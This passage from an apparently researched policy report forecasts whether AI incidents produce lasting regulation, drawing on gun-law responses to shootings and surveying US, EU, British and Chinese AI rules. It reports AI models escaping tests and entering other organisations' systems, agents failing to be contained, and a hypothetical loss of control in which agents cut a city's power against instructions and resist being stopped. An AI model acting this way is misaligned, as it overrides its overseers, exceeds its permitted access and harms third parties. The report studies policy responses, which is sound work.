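Another witness, Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos, described a true near miss in which an attacker using an AI system tried and failed to get into the industrial network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. He wanted better information-sharing and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack. As after the Colonial Pipeline attack, the proposals focused on the organizations being attacked.

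Lawsuits could proceed without a majority in Congress. On 29 September a legal campaign group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order forbidding the company and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, California filed its own suit on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Congress could still block such lawsuits, as it did most lawsuits against gun makers in 2005.

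### What the president did without Congress

In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two leading AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check who was foreign, so it suspended the models for everyone. Three months later, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

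The department lifted the controls within weeks, later the same month. Still, they had restricted released AI models, and imposing them required no vote. Trump's opposition to AI laws is therefore a poor guide to what his officials might do in an emergency.

After the breach, the administration preferred voluntary measures. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that in August the administration described a security framework for advanced models to a handful of companies without publishing the details, and that more than two dozen advocates asked to see it. On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board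 committee to read the audit reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, so this report does not count it as regulation. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. If the audits became routine, a later Congress could make them compulsory at little extra cost to the companies. The accord could also give opponents of a law a reason to wait, but it did not cause the Senate talks to fail, because they had already stalled.

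In late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's effect on household electricity costs, rather than on rogue agents (News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026)).

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. Johnson and Cruz, two of the people who had stood in the way, will then lose their posts as Speaker and committee chairman. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. He wants the Kill Switch Act passed in the lame duck session, but at the end of November it was still in committee.

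On 19 November a group of 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They cited the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's later admission that its own models had escaped tests and entered other organisations' systems (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). A caucus cannot pass or block legislation, but it can keep members working on a subject after news coverage fades. Seven is also a respectable number of Republicans to join while the White House opposes regulation.

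The FRONTIER Act shows how a law prompted by AI dangers could reduce regulation. The bill, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. The federal response to a smaller incident could then have prevented a state from going further after a disaster. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She had not published the new text by the end of the month.

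California has continued to pass AI laws. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess new advanced models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires a kill switch. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so the breach can at most have helped them through their final stages.

A bill will still need 60 votes in the new Senate, along with Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes the veto as a way to get light-touch rules. Similar bargaining kept the 2022 gun law narrow. A federal standard is possible, as Smith (2026) suggests in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, but before 2029 it would probably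 have to be one Trump could accept.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT about suicide. Both families sued, and Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, campaigned for new laws.

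New York's 2025 budget included a law requiring operators of AI companions to have a way to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to help, and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. In October 2025 Newsom signed California's SB 243, which forbids operators to run a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. People harmed by a violation can sue. The California law barely counts as restrictive in the sense used here, because it sets a condition for offering the product, but companies can meet that condition fairly cheaply.

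On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that the legislature had also passed. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, and he feared it might become a total ban for minors. Character.AI then went further than SB 243 required. By the end of November 2025, while facing several lawsuits, it had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

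Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

These deaths came one at a time, and none was a focusing event on the scale of a massacre. They still led to binding laws, which the breach had not done by December. The victims were young, their parents could explain in a hearing room what had happened, and the remedies did not threaten the companies' main business. The states also had more time. A year passed between Garcia's lawsuit, which made her son's death widely known, and SB 243, whereas Congress had had less than five months since the breach.

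### Shootings by people who had used chatbots

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The suspect had exchanged many messages with ChatGPT, and a year later James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, opened an investigation into OpenAI. Uthmeier also refuses to defend the state's minimum age for buying a rifle. His case against OpenAI may be sound, but it offers something other than the gun laws to blame for the shooting. Birkland's prediction of rival explanations applies here too, and AI is one of them.

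In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account in June 2025 because of violent messages. Staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. After the attack, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives, and the company promised to refer more such cases to the police.

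The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight people, yet it led to milder demands on AI companies than the Hugging Face incident, which killed no one. The debate after the shooting was mostly about when a company should warn the police, which is a reporting duty rather than a limit on building AI. When an attacker has talked to a chatbot, people can also plausibly blame the guns, the family and the police, so they are less likely to demand limits on building AI. The same could happen after a far larger attack by terrorists who had used AI for advice.

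### Responses outside the United States

The clearest case of an AI incident leading to a ban involved Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI. Around the start of 2026, users used it to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, then restored access within about three weeks after receiving promises of better safeguards. British ministers brought into force a law that Parliament had already passed, making it an offence to create such images. In May, European Union negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that make such images, in the same package that delayed other parts of the AI Act.

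Ready-made proposals mattered here, as they had after Dunblane and thalidomide. The ban also met much less opposition than a limit on training advanced models would, because hardly any company would publicly defend the banned use of AI.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. *Business Quarter* reported that Burnham had indicated these principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

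That order of business makes restriction harder. A British government with a majority can pass a law without foreign agreement, whereas the G20 works by consensus. American officials had urged its members in early September to take a hands-off approach to AI. A compact they could sign would probably contain principles and perhaps some reporting, but nothing to stop a company from releasing a model. It might still be useful as a ready forum, like the one governments had after Chernobyl.

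### What a near miss can tell a forecaster

The breach led to the first step from event to lasting law, public attention, and to much of the second, as influential people in both parties blamed gaps in existing law. Progress stopped at the third step, mostly for reasons a forecaster could have listed in advance: a hostile president and Speaker, the 60-vote rule, a dispute over state laws and the election calendar. Most of these obstacles would also matter after a disaster.

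The failure to pass a law is nevertheless weak evidence about what would follow many deaths. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 40 per cent chance that Congress was the kind that would restrict AI after a disaster. Such a Congress might still have had only a 10 per cent chance of passing a law within five months of a breach that killed nobody, compared with 2 per cent for a less willing Congress. After seeing no law, the forecaster should lower the 40 per cent to

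(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.98) ≈ 0.38

or 38 per cent. The inputs are invented, but the change stays small whenever neither kind of Congress was likely to act on a near miss. It is too early to call the breach a failure in any case. Under the two-year limit used here, a law responding to it could pass as late as July 2028.

The few very deadly attacks in the gun studies also drew stronger reactions than the rest. Voters' reaction to a breach of a company most of them had never heard of is weak evidence of how they would react to 150 deaths in a blackout.

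Near misses can also change the response to a later disaster. Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that by mid-September members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some meant to help the industry grow. If a disaster happened in 2027, several shutdown and testing proposals would therefore already be written, which Kingdon would consider a large part of getting a law passed. But after a run of incidents that kill nobody, people might also come to see rogue agents as a nuisance they can live with. Some of the gun studies similarly suggest that a second nearby shooting changes fewer minds than the first.

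## How long AI rules have lasted so far

The AI rules that governments have already adopted give early evidence of how long a law passed after an AI disaster might last, although none of them followed a disaster and none is close to ten years old. So far, new administrations have easily dropped presidential orders and agency rules. Legislatures have mostly kept their statutes, but they have delayed or rewritten some of the most demanding parts before companies had to comply.

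| Rule | Legal form | Main demand | Start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | Executive order | Report large training runs and safety tests | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export rule on AI chips and models | Agency rule | Obtain a licence for many exports | Due May 2025 | Dropped two days before it was due |
| Seoul safety commitments | Voluntary pledge | Publish safety plans | May 2024 | No legal force |
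| Colorado's AI Act | State statute | Guard against discrimination by AI | Due February 2026, then June 2026 | Replaced by a narrower law |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed bill | Hold back models that pose unreasonable risks | Never | Never law |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | Publish safety plans and report incidents | January 2026 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | Publish safety plans and report incidents | January 2027 | Not yet in effect |
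| EU AI Act, banned uses | EU statute | Stop social scoring and some other uses | February 2025 | In force, with new bans added |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | EU statute | Document models and reduce serious risks | August 2025 | In force, with penalties since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU statute | Manage risks in hiring, credit and similar uses | Due August 2026 and August 2027 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

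### Orders, agency rules and pledges

President Joe Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in the Commerce Department, survived under a new name.

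In its last week, the Biden administration also issued a restrictive rule. Companies would have needed a licence to export advanced AI chips to most countries, or to send abroad the weights of the most powerful closed models (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a model). The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Export rules are exempt from most of the public consultation that an agency must normally carry out before dropping a rule, so other agency rules may last longer.

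Voluntary pledges are even weaker. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety plans by February 2025. Several missed the deadline, and nobody could penalise them for it.

Much of the world's AI governance takes these weaker forms. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. If a disaster happened in one of them, lawmakers would have few binding rules to tighten.

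### Colorado's law

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 but urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. The act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes it as the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI. Legislators first delayed its start from February to June 2026. By the spring, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax, both the technology industry and groups that wanted regulation were criticising the rules.

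Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI bias law on 9 April 2026, and the federal government joined the case two weeks later. The state's attorney general joined them in asking the court to suspend the deadlines, since the legislature might change the law. A magistrate judge then temporarily shielded companies from penalties, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported.

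The legislature replaced the act in less than two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that sponsors introduced the new bill on 1 May, the House passed it by 57 votes to 6, and the Senate gave its final approval by 34 to 1 on 12 May. From January 2027, companies must tell people when AI helps to make an important decision about them and offer a human review if the outcome is bad. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct any fixable violation before suing.

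The lawsuit probably hurried the legislature, but it wasn't the only reason for the retreat, because legislators had been trying to rewrite the act for two years and almost none of them voted to keep it. The replacement is still substantial. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that it covers organisations of every size, including nonprofits. But business groups are already asking for more time. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the state publishes its final rules. The attorney general has so far offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

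### California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

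New York made a similar change within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also forbade the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the AI Law Tracker.

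These laws may well last, but the governors had already removed the parts that companies most wanted to fight. If SB 53 is still in force in 2036, that will show that a reporting duty can last ten years, but it will be much weaker evidence that a licensing requirement or a ban can.

Other states have continued in the same direction. In June 2026 the Illinois legislature sent its governor a bill that added independent audits to the California and New York model. The bill passed almost unanimously, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

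### The European Union

The EU AI Act is the strongest test so far of whether AI rules last, because it is a statute and parts of it are restrictive. It became law in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The strictest rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law postponing them came into force on 27 July, according to Garrigues.

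The delay is sixteen months for stand-alone systems and one year, from August 2027, for AI built into regulated products. One practical reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, under the amendment, stand-alone systems already on the market before December 2027 will also have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later. A company can therefore avoid many of the rules by releasing a product early and not changing it substantially, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

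The same amendment contained the ban on sexualised images that followed the Grok scandal, and it gave more power to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. DLA Piper fairly says that the amendment does not suspend the act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

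Enforcement has started slowly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). National governments are further behind. By March, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 governments had told the Commission which office would be its contact point for enforcement (Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The rules for high-risk AI will depend heavily on those national offices.

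Colorado and the EU both made their largest retreats before the duties took effect. Patashnik's work on why reforms last suggests this was because few companies had yet invested in complying, so few would lose anything from a delay. But the duties that lawmakers delayed were also among the most expensive, so cost may explain the retreats as much as timing does. The rules that survived are at most 22 months old.

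### Federal pressure on state laws

Most American AI law comes from the states, and federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override it. After the Senate rejected a block on state AI laws in July 2025, Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When that failed too, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December.

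The order does not cancel any state law, as Taft's *Executive Order 14365* points out. Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress has given it, can do that. The order gives federal officials several other ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general had to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and make those states ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.
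- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard that would replace conflicting state ones.

Only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In late June, the Commerce Department's list was more than three months overdue. The FTC proposed its statement in July, and the privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to override state law.

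The task force has not yet tested the broader legal argument either. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that Colorado's law was the only state law the December order singled out. But the Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintended differences between racial and other groups while allowing programmes that promote diversity. That argument would not help much against SB 53, which does not concern discrimination. Challengers would more likely argue that SB 53 forces companies to speak, an objection the December order mentions.

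State legislators do not seem deterred. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them. The order also directed officials not to propose overriding state child safety laws, so the chatbot laws are less at risk of being overridden than laws about catastrophic risk.

### How a federal law could weaken state ones

Congress can override state AI laws, which the president cannot do. Suppose an AI-directed blackout kills 150 people, and within four months California forbids developers to release their most advanced models without a licence. A year later Congress passes a law that requires audits and incident reports and bars states from imposing other duties on developers. The federal law would be stricter than the earlier rules in most states, but it would end licensing in California without any legislator having voted on a bill to repeal it.

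Something similar happened with junk email. In September 2003 California passed a law, due to take effect on 1 January 2004, that banned companies from sending advertising by email without the recipient's consent. Before that date, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which was due to take effect the same day. It overrode most of California's law and let companies send such messages until the recipient asked them to stop.

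Federal preemption could keep states from responding to a disaster while the public is still paying attention. A House draft of June 2026 would have given large developers new duties on catastrophic risk while barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Its sponsors later narrowed that bar. If the original version had become law and a disaster had happened in the first year, states could not have limited how companies built AI until the three years were over, when public attention would probably have faded.

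A federal law can instead set a minimum and leave stricter state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's revised outline of the FRONTIER Act takes this approach but leaves room for dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". A company could claim, for example, that a federal audit protects the public better than a state licence, and a court might take years to decide.

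Congress does not always side with the industry after a disaster. In 2004 a federal regulator stopped states from applying their laws on abusive lending to national banks, and after the financial crisis the Dodd-Frank Act made it harder to override state laws in this way. Preemption may also be worth accepting in exchange for stronger federal powers. The Senate draft of September 2026 combined it with a federal power to block unsafe models, though Stan reported that companies could have challenged those decisions in court. Neither California nor New York has given its officials the power to block unsafe models, and a federal statute would be much harder to repeal than an executive order.

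### When the technology outgrows the rule

A restriction can also become ineffective without being amended or repealed. SB 53 requires a published report on each new frontier model, which it defines as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. This definition is based on the assumption that the most capable models need the most computing, which becomes less true as developers find ways to build equally capable models with less. A model below the threshold can escape the reporting requirement however capable it is.

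The problem grows with time. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needs *C* operations today will need

C / g^t

after *t* years. If *g* is 3, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, less than 4 per cent of the threshold. The value of *g* is only an illustration, but any steady improvement has the same effect in the end.

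Legislators could keep lowering the threshold to match. Each reduction would bring in smaller companies, and eventually universities and hobbyists, who would have a reason to oppose the law. Canada's long-gun register ran into trouble partly because it covered so many ordinary owners. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid some of this, but officials would need good tests and have to replace them as models improved.

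Lists of named products go out of date even faster. Gun makers had to alter their products to get around the 1994 assault weapons ban, but AI companies already release new models several times a year. After two years, a ban on specific models might not cover any still in use.

How easily officials can update a rule therefore matters a good deal. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature has to pass any change. The European Commission can adjust its threshold, currently 10^25 operations, without a new statute, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as covered. That makes the EU's rule easier to keep up to date, but a Commission under pressure from industry could also raise the threshold until few models exceeded it.

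## What carries over from guns to AI, with a worked forecast

Restrictions on AI should be easier to pass after a disaster than gun laws have been, because they would burden a few companies instead of millions of owners. They may be harder to keep, since the technology changes quickly, rival countries compete over it and more businesses depend on it every year. In the forecast below, which starts from the record of European shootings, the chance of a lasting restriction in the United States is about 25 per cent after a deadly loss of control over an AI system, and about 5 per cent after a costly cyberattack that killed nobody. Either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because there are so few past cases.

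### How AI differs from guns

A law on advanced AI would bind at most a few dozen companies, while a gun law binds everyone who owns the guns it covers. Hurka found that European countries with many gun owners debated their laws after a shooting as readily as others, but were much less likely to change them quickly. Austria and Switzerland changed nothing, though Belgium, where guns are also common, acted fast. The small number of AI developers should therefore make a restriction easier to pass. It should also make enforcement easier, because officials know who the companies are and where they run their data centres.

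Downloadable models are the closest thing AI has to guns already in private hands, and they are harder to recall. British police could destroy surrendered pistols, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so no buyback could remove them from circulation. A restriction would probably cover only new models, much as the American ban of 1994 covered only new guns. That would make it easier to pass, since users would keep what they had, but a later attack with an old or foreign model would make it look pointless. Fast progress helps a little, because most people replace an AI model with a better one within a year or two, whereas a rifle made in 1950 still works. A limit on new models would therefore soon cover most of the AI in everyday use.

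American courts are less of a threat to AI laws than to gun laws, because the Constitution explicitly protects gun ownership but not AI. Developers could still argue that a restriction violates free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a judge might see requiring a licence to publish model weights as similar to requiring one to publish a book. But in 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The same year, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law against TikTok on national security grounds, despite users' free speech objections. A law limiting what companies sell would probably survive, while a ban on publishing weights would be at more risk.

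Rivalry with China works against restricting AI. Gun control faced no such obstacle, since Britain lost nothing when France went on selling pistols. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal research institute LawAI, argues that any practical plan to slow AI has to include a policy on China, whether that means holding back its developers or making a deal with its government. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed doing both. The rivalry is a bigger obstacle to halting AI development than to testing models. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, describes testing before release as the strongest point of agreement between the two countries. Even so, an executive order Trump signed in June 2026 rejected compulsory licensing and directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government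 up to 30 days with a model before releasing it.

Economic dependence on AI also works against restriction. When a government bans a rifle, few businesses outside the gun trade lose money. AI is spreading through ordinary firms each year, so restrictions would probably meet more resistance after a disaster in 2035 than after the same disaster in 2027. France's dependence on nuclear power likewise worked against restriction after Chernobyl.

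After a shooting, people can blame the gun or the person who fired it, and they would have a similar choice after an attack planned with a chatbot. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that more than 200 experts placed responsibility mainly on the leading developers and on those who govern AI. Voters may disagree, but the gun record suggests that disputes over blame affect whether laws change less than one would expect. Hurka tested whether rival explanations for shootings protect existing gun laws and found no consistent effect. After a 19-year-old killed 16 people at a school in Erfurt in 2002, Germans argued about violent media, the education system and school security, but Germany still tightened its gun law. After a gunman killed 12 people in Cumbria, in north-west England, in 2010, the debate focused on gun control, but the law did not change. Opponents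 of reform stayed united in Britain, whereas in Germany some Christian Democrats broke ranks early.

Most governments that banned guns had to go through parliament, but national security agencies can restrict an AI system without a new law. The Commerce Department did this when it briefly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Such powers make some restriction more likely after an AI disaster, but they may make a lasting one less likely, because an order can satisfy the public for a while and officials can quietly lift it later.

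### A base rate from European shootings

For each of the seventeen shootings he studied, Hurka judged both whether the law changed and how far. After a gunman killed eight local councillors in Nanterre, near Paris, in 2002, France added only mental health checks, which Hurka rated a small change. Germany made substantial changes after Erfurt, raising age requirements and banning some pump-action guns. Only Dunblane led to a large prohibition.

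The national histories include seven major gun measures that legislatures passed more than ten years ago: Britain's two bans, Australia's ban and its waiting period, Canada's licences and its long-gun register, and the American ban of 1994. Six of the seven, or 86 per cent, were still in force on their tenth anniversary. This survival rate is generous because it counts the Canadian register, which Parliament abolished seven years after that anniversary, and leaves out the American bump stock rule, which failed in less than ten years.

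The table shows how often each outcome followed a shooting, first for all 17 and then for the nine severe ones, which each killed more than seven people. The 95 per cent range gives the underlying rates that could plausibly have produced the count for the severe shootings. The last column gives the rate for severe shootings multiplied by 86 per cent.

| Outcome | All 17 shootings | 9 severe shootings | 95% range for the 9 | Outcome that lasts ten years |
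|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate about gun law | 12 (71%) | 8 (89%) | 52–100% | |
| Any change in the law | 6 (35%) | 5 (56%) | 21–86% | 48% |
| Substantial change or more | 4 (24%) | 3 (33%) | 7–70% | 29% |
| Large prohibition | 1 (6%) | 1 (11%) | 0–48% | 10% |

The row for substantial changes fits restrictive AI regulation best. A small change, such as the extra police powers over gun storage that Germany adopted after the Winnenden school shooting of 2009, is more like an audit requirement. A licensing law for AI, on the other hand, need not go as far as Britain's handgun ban. Written out in steps, the calculation for that row is

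8/9 × 3/8 × 6/7 ≈ 0.29

The first fraction is the chance that a severe shooting leads to a debate about gun law. The second is the chance that such a debate leads to a substantial new law, and the third is the chance that the law lasts.

The result is sensitive to single cases. If one more of the nine severe shootings had led to a substantial law, it would rise to 38 per cent, and one fewer would lower it to 19. Multiplying the low ends of the ranges for passing and for survival gives about 3 per cent, and multiplying the high ends gives about 70. The two rates are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the ranges themselves may be too narrow, because they treat the shootings as independent even though Britain, Finland, France and Germany each had two of the nine.

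It is also uncertain whether severity makes a change in the law more likely. The law changed after five of the nine severe shootings and one of the eight others, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in eleven. Choosing shootings by press coverage gives a similar answer. Eleven of the 17 got at least 21 articles in a national newspaper within a week, and four of those, or 36 per cent, led to a substantial change. An AI disaster that everyone noticed would at least prompt debate about regulation, unlike the killing of 15 people in the French towns of Solliès-Pont and Cuers in 1995, which the press-coverage test leaves out. That shooting got four articles in *Le Monde* and led to no debate about gun law.

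Wide ranges are normal in forecasts of this kind. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the report of an expert workshop, gave a central forecast of 34 per cent, with a range of 11 to 61 per cent.

### Three disasters in four places

The base rate comes from one kind of event in one part of the world, so it needs adjusting for the disaster and the country. The estimates cover three imaginary disasters in the next two or three years:

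- In the cyberattack, an AI system shuts down payment networks for days and causes $5 billion in losses, but nobody dies.
- In the misuse attack, terrorists use an AI model to help them make a biological weapon and kill 500 people.
- In the loss of control, a company's AI agents cut off a city's electricity against instructions and work around attempts to stop them, and 150 people die.

The table gives this report's estimates of the chance that the affected jurisdiction would adopt a new restriction within two years and still be enforcing it after ten. The ranges in brackets are judgements, not statistical intervals.

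| Place | Cyberattack | Misuse attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5% (1–12%) | 15% (5–30%) | 25% (10–45%) |
| European Union | 10% (3–25%) | 25% (10–45%) | 40% (20–60%) |
| Britain | 10% (3–25%) | 25% (10–45%) | 45% (20–65%) |
| China | 15% (3–35%) | 25% (8–50%) | 35% (10–60%) |

**United States.** A state law counts here if it binds the largest developers, as a Californian law would. The estimate for the loss of control starts from the 33 per cent chance of a substantial law after a severe shooting. A disaster that killed 150 people would be far deadlier than any shooting Hurka studied, and the law would burden few voters. But a federal law would still face the Senate's 60-vote rule and, until January 2029, Trump's veto. If the two were independent, a 20 per cent chance of a federal law and a 30 per cent chance of a state law would give a 44 per cent chance of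 at least one. They would tend to pass or fail together, so the estimate is 40 per cent.

The American survival rate is 65 per cent rather than 86 because Congress could override a state law and a threshold based on computing power could become outdated. Trump's order against state AI laws adds some uncertainty. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* tracks a prediction that the Supreme Court will find the order unconstitutional, but the court has not yet ruled. Multiplying 40 per cent by 65 per cent gives 26 per cent, which is rounded to 25 in the table. The chance of passing a law is 25 per cent after the misuse attack, when many people would blame the terrorists. It is 8 per cent after the cyberattack, when new duties would probably fall on the banks, as they did on pipeline operators after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

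The incidents of 2026 are one reason not to make the forecast lower. In November 2007 a student killed eight people at a school in Jokela, Finland, and politicians debated the gun law without changing it. Ten months later another student killed ten people in Kauhajoki, and this time the law changed. Hurka thinks the second shooting revived a reform that was in danger of stalling. The breach of Hugging Face could turn out to be the AI equivalent of Jokela, especially as it was not an isolated case. LawAI notes that within a few weeks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents.

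In the **European Union**, the chances of passing a law after the three disasters are 15, 35 and 55 per cent, and a law that passes has a 75 per cent chance of surviving. The EU already has an AI law that it could amend, and it tightened its firearms directive about 18 months after the Paris attacks of 2015. The cyberattack fits the EU's current rules badly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Hugging Face breach may not have been a "serious incident" under the act's rules for AI systems, because "property" there seems to mean physical objects. The Commission has tried to use its guidelines on AI models to work around this gap. A new restriction's survival would also depend on how well it kept up with the technology. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, 81 per cent thought it likely or very likely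 that AI would outpace regulators over the next decade.

**Britain.** A government with a majority could pass a law within months, as happened after Dunblane, so the chances of passing one are 12, 35 and 60 per cent. Both of Britain's big gun bans have lasted, but an AI law's chance of surviving is only 75 per cent, because many leading models come from abroad and companies could press ministers by withholding new ones from British customers.

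**China.** Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of public chatbot, and officials could tighten those rules without a contested vote. The chances of passing a restriction are therefore 25, 45 and 60 per cent. The chance that a restriction survives is only 55 per cent, because the government can loosen rules just as easily. After a high-speed train crash near Wenzhou killed 40 people in 2011, it cut train speeds and stopped approving new lines for a time. By 2017, trains between Beijing and Shanghai were back at the old top speed. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether officials were still enforcing an AI rule.

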